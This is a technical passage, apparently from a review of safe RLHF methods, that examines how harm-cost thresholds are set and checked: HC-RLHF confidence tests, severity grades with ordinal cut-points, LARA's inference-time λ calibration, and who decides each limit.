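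If the test responses are independent and the sample average is roughly normal, the chance of returning a policy whose true average is above τ is at most the limit the developer sets, such as 10%. The test prompts must also resemble those that users will send, which may not hold once people start looking for weaknesses. Chittepu and colleagues saw no failures in 30 trials with a 10% limit, which is only just enough to put the failure rate below 10% with 95% confidence.

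The "true average" in this guarantee is that of the learned cost. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model on the ranking loss alone and deliberately left out the label terms that Dai and colleagues had used, so nothing in the data ties a cost of 0 to acceptable behaviour.

In the four-response example, under the second set of costs, a chatbot trained without any weight on harm gives full instructions in 64% of its answers. Its average cost is still only −0.36, with a standard deviation of 1.2. With 4,000 test responses, the upper bound on the average cost is −0.34, so the chatbot passes easily. More test data would only make it more certain that the chatbot meets a limit that is in the wrong place.

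Arbitrary offsets also affect the margin. If a cost model adds 2 to every cost on half the prompts and subtracts 2 on the other half, the average stays the same, but the standard deviation in this example grows from 1.2 to 2.3. The constraint becomes stricter even though no response has become more harmful.

HC-RLHF policies may still be safer in practice. On 100 test prompts, GPT-4 judged the HC-RLHF policy less harmful than the Safe RLHF policy 46% of the time and more harmful 29%. Both used the same cost model. Some of the difference may come from training under a stricter limit, since the margin has the same effect as lowering τ.

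The statistical test would be more informative if it used something other than the learned cost itself. Testing the difference in cost between the reference model and the new policy on the same prompts would guarantee a real improvement on the learned scale, whatever the offsets. Testing human safe/unsafe labels instead would put an upper limit on the share of responses that people reject, as the calculation with 299 labels does.

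### Grades of severity

Instead of a yes/no label, raters can give each response a grade, say harmless, mild, serious or severe. Ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for such data, gives each response a cost and learns cut-points ζ₁ < ζ₂ < ζ₃ that separate the grades. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, set out its usual form. For a response with cost c,

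probability of grade k or lower = σ(ζₖ − c).

Suppose the cut-points are 0, 1.5 and 4. A response with a cost of 2 then has a 12% chance of a "harmless" grade, 26% of "mild", 50% of "serious" and 12% of "severe". Training adjusts the costs and cut-points together to make the raters' grades as probable as possible. Adding the same constant to every cost and cut-point doesn't change these probabilities, and a limit placed at a cut-point shifts by the same amount, so it still allows the same responses.

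Yes/no labels let costs drift when all the responses to a prompt have the same label, and grades partly solve this problem. A "mild" grade is improbable if the cost is far above or below the range between two cut-points, so a prompt whose responses are all mild gets a definite offset. Costs can still drift downwards for soup recipes, which are all harmless, and upwards for responses that everyone calls severe.

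Afsharrad and colleagues use cut-points to divide the gap between two responses' scores, because their raters compare two responses and say whether one is slightly or significantly better. Earlier systems chose such numbers by hand. *Llama 2* tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for four strengths of preference. Afsharrad and colleagues learn them from data instead, and on new data about 85% of the predictions were within one level of the rater's answer. Graded comparisons could help a cost model estimate how much worse one response is than another. But prompt offsets cancel when one score is subtracted from the other, so these cut-points don't determine where zero should be on the cost scale.

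Grades for single responses show where raters draw the line between mild and serious harm, but not whether a chatbot should be allowed to cause mild harm. In the example, a developer who allows only harmless responses would set the per-response limit at 0, and one who also allows mild harm would set it at 1.5. Both could use the same cost model and answers. Grades from more raters would make both limits more precise but wouldn't give a reason to prefer either.

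Whoever writes the grading guide also influences the threshold. If they regrade wrong advice about a common medicine from "mild" to "serious", the cut-points move too. To set a limit on the average, the developer must decide how often each grade may occur, perhaps 1 response in 100 for mild harm and 1 in 100,000 for severe harm. Setting a separate limit for each grade prevents harmless responses from offsetting a severely harmful one.

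Some researchers skip the cut-points and assign numbers directly. In *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026), the classifier Qwen-3-Guard checks each answer. A safe answer earns up to 1.5 points if the prompt was harmful and up to 0.5 if it was sensitive, while an unsafe answer earns 0. Complying with a sensitive prompt earns a further point. These numbers depend on the type of prompt, not the severity of the harm. They set a trade-off between safety and helpfulness but don't set a limit.

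### Changing the limit after training

A developer who isn't sure which threshold to use may want to try several, but each normally requires another training run. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) presents LARA, a method that avoids the extra training runs by leaving the language model unchanged. LARA generates 20 responses to a prompt with the model and returns the one with the highest reward minus λ times cost.

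To find λ for a given τ, they use the same kind of reweighting as Huang and colleagues, on 20 responses to each of 2,000 prompts. The average cost never rises as λ rises, so a binary search finds λ quickly. They repeat the search on 10,000 random resamples of the prompts, which takes about two minutes in total, and use a λ near the top of the resulting range to be cautious. The method can also guide a model word by word, but the link between λ and τ is then only approximate.

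They tested how the choice of τ affects Llama-3.2-3B:

| τ | λ | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.5 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.5 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5 | none | cannot be met |

Every threshold that makes a difference lies in a range about one unit wide. Above −3.5, the constraint has no effect. At −5, no λ is large enough to satisfy it, because the method can only choose among responses the model already produces.

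In their main experiments, Chittepu and colleagues set τ to −4 for Llama and 0.8 for Qwen-2.5-3B. They explain that Llama already had a low average cost, so it could meet a stricter limit, whereas Qwen needed a looser one. They call this choice principled because λ rises steadily as τ tightens and the method meets every feasible limit. These results show that the method enforces the chosen limit, but they don't justify allowing Qwen a higher cost than Llama. Neither number corresponds to a known level of harm, because they trained their cost model on comparisons alone.

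It is also unclear how much the adjustment changes in practice. A separate cost model from Dai and colleagues' team scored responses chosen with λ = 0 as far more harmful than those chosen with the calibrated λ. But when GPT-4o-mini rated responses chosen in this way from 1 to 10, its harmlessness scores hardly changed with λ, although they did improve with λ when LARA guided the model word by word. Chittepu and colleagues think GPT-4o-mini's ratings are the problem. Its scores for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned models, so it may mostly have rated general quality. That is plausible, but a higher λ may instead mainly select responses that cost models score as safer, whether or not they are. Human ratings of the same responses would help decide between these explanations.

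### Who sets the limit

The five approaches differ in what they limit and in who makes the decisive choice:

| Approach | Data it needs | Absolute limit? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin over the reference model | Harm comparisons and the reference model's responses | No | The developer chooses the margin and the reference model |
| Cut-off on held-out judgements | Safe/unsafe labels for new responses | Yes, for those raters and that kind of response | Raters judge what is unsafe, and the developer chooses the tolerable error rates |
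| Margin for sampling error | Extra test prompts | Only if τ already is one | The developer chooses τ and the level of confidence |
| Severity grades | A grade for each response | Yes, once someone chooses a grade | The guide's authors define the grades, raters apply them, and the developer chooses the worst one allowed |
| Adjustment at inference | Reward and cost scores for sampled responses | Only if τ already is one | Whoever sets τ, possibly after training |

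Both approaches that provide an absolute limit rely on judgements of single responses. Checking a reward score against a gold model doesn't provide such a limit, because it only shows how far the score can be trusted.

A team can combine several approaches. A hospital could have clinicians write the grading guide and decide that at most 1% of answers may be worse than mild. The developer could use LARA to produce answers at five values of τ without training five models, and ask clinicians to grade a sample from each. Any of the five settings could pass by chance, so 95% confidence in the whole procedure requires 459 answers per setting with none worse than mild, compared with 299 if only one setting were tested. The hospital would then use the loosest setting that passed. Nobody would need to interpret the value of τ itself, because the clinicians would have judged the answers it produces.
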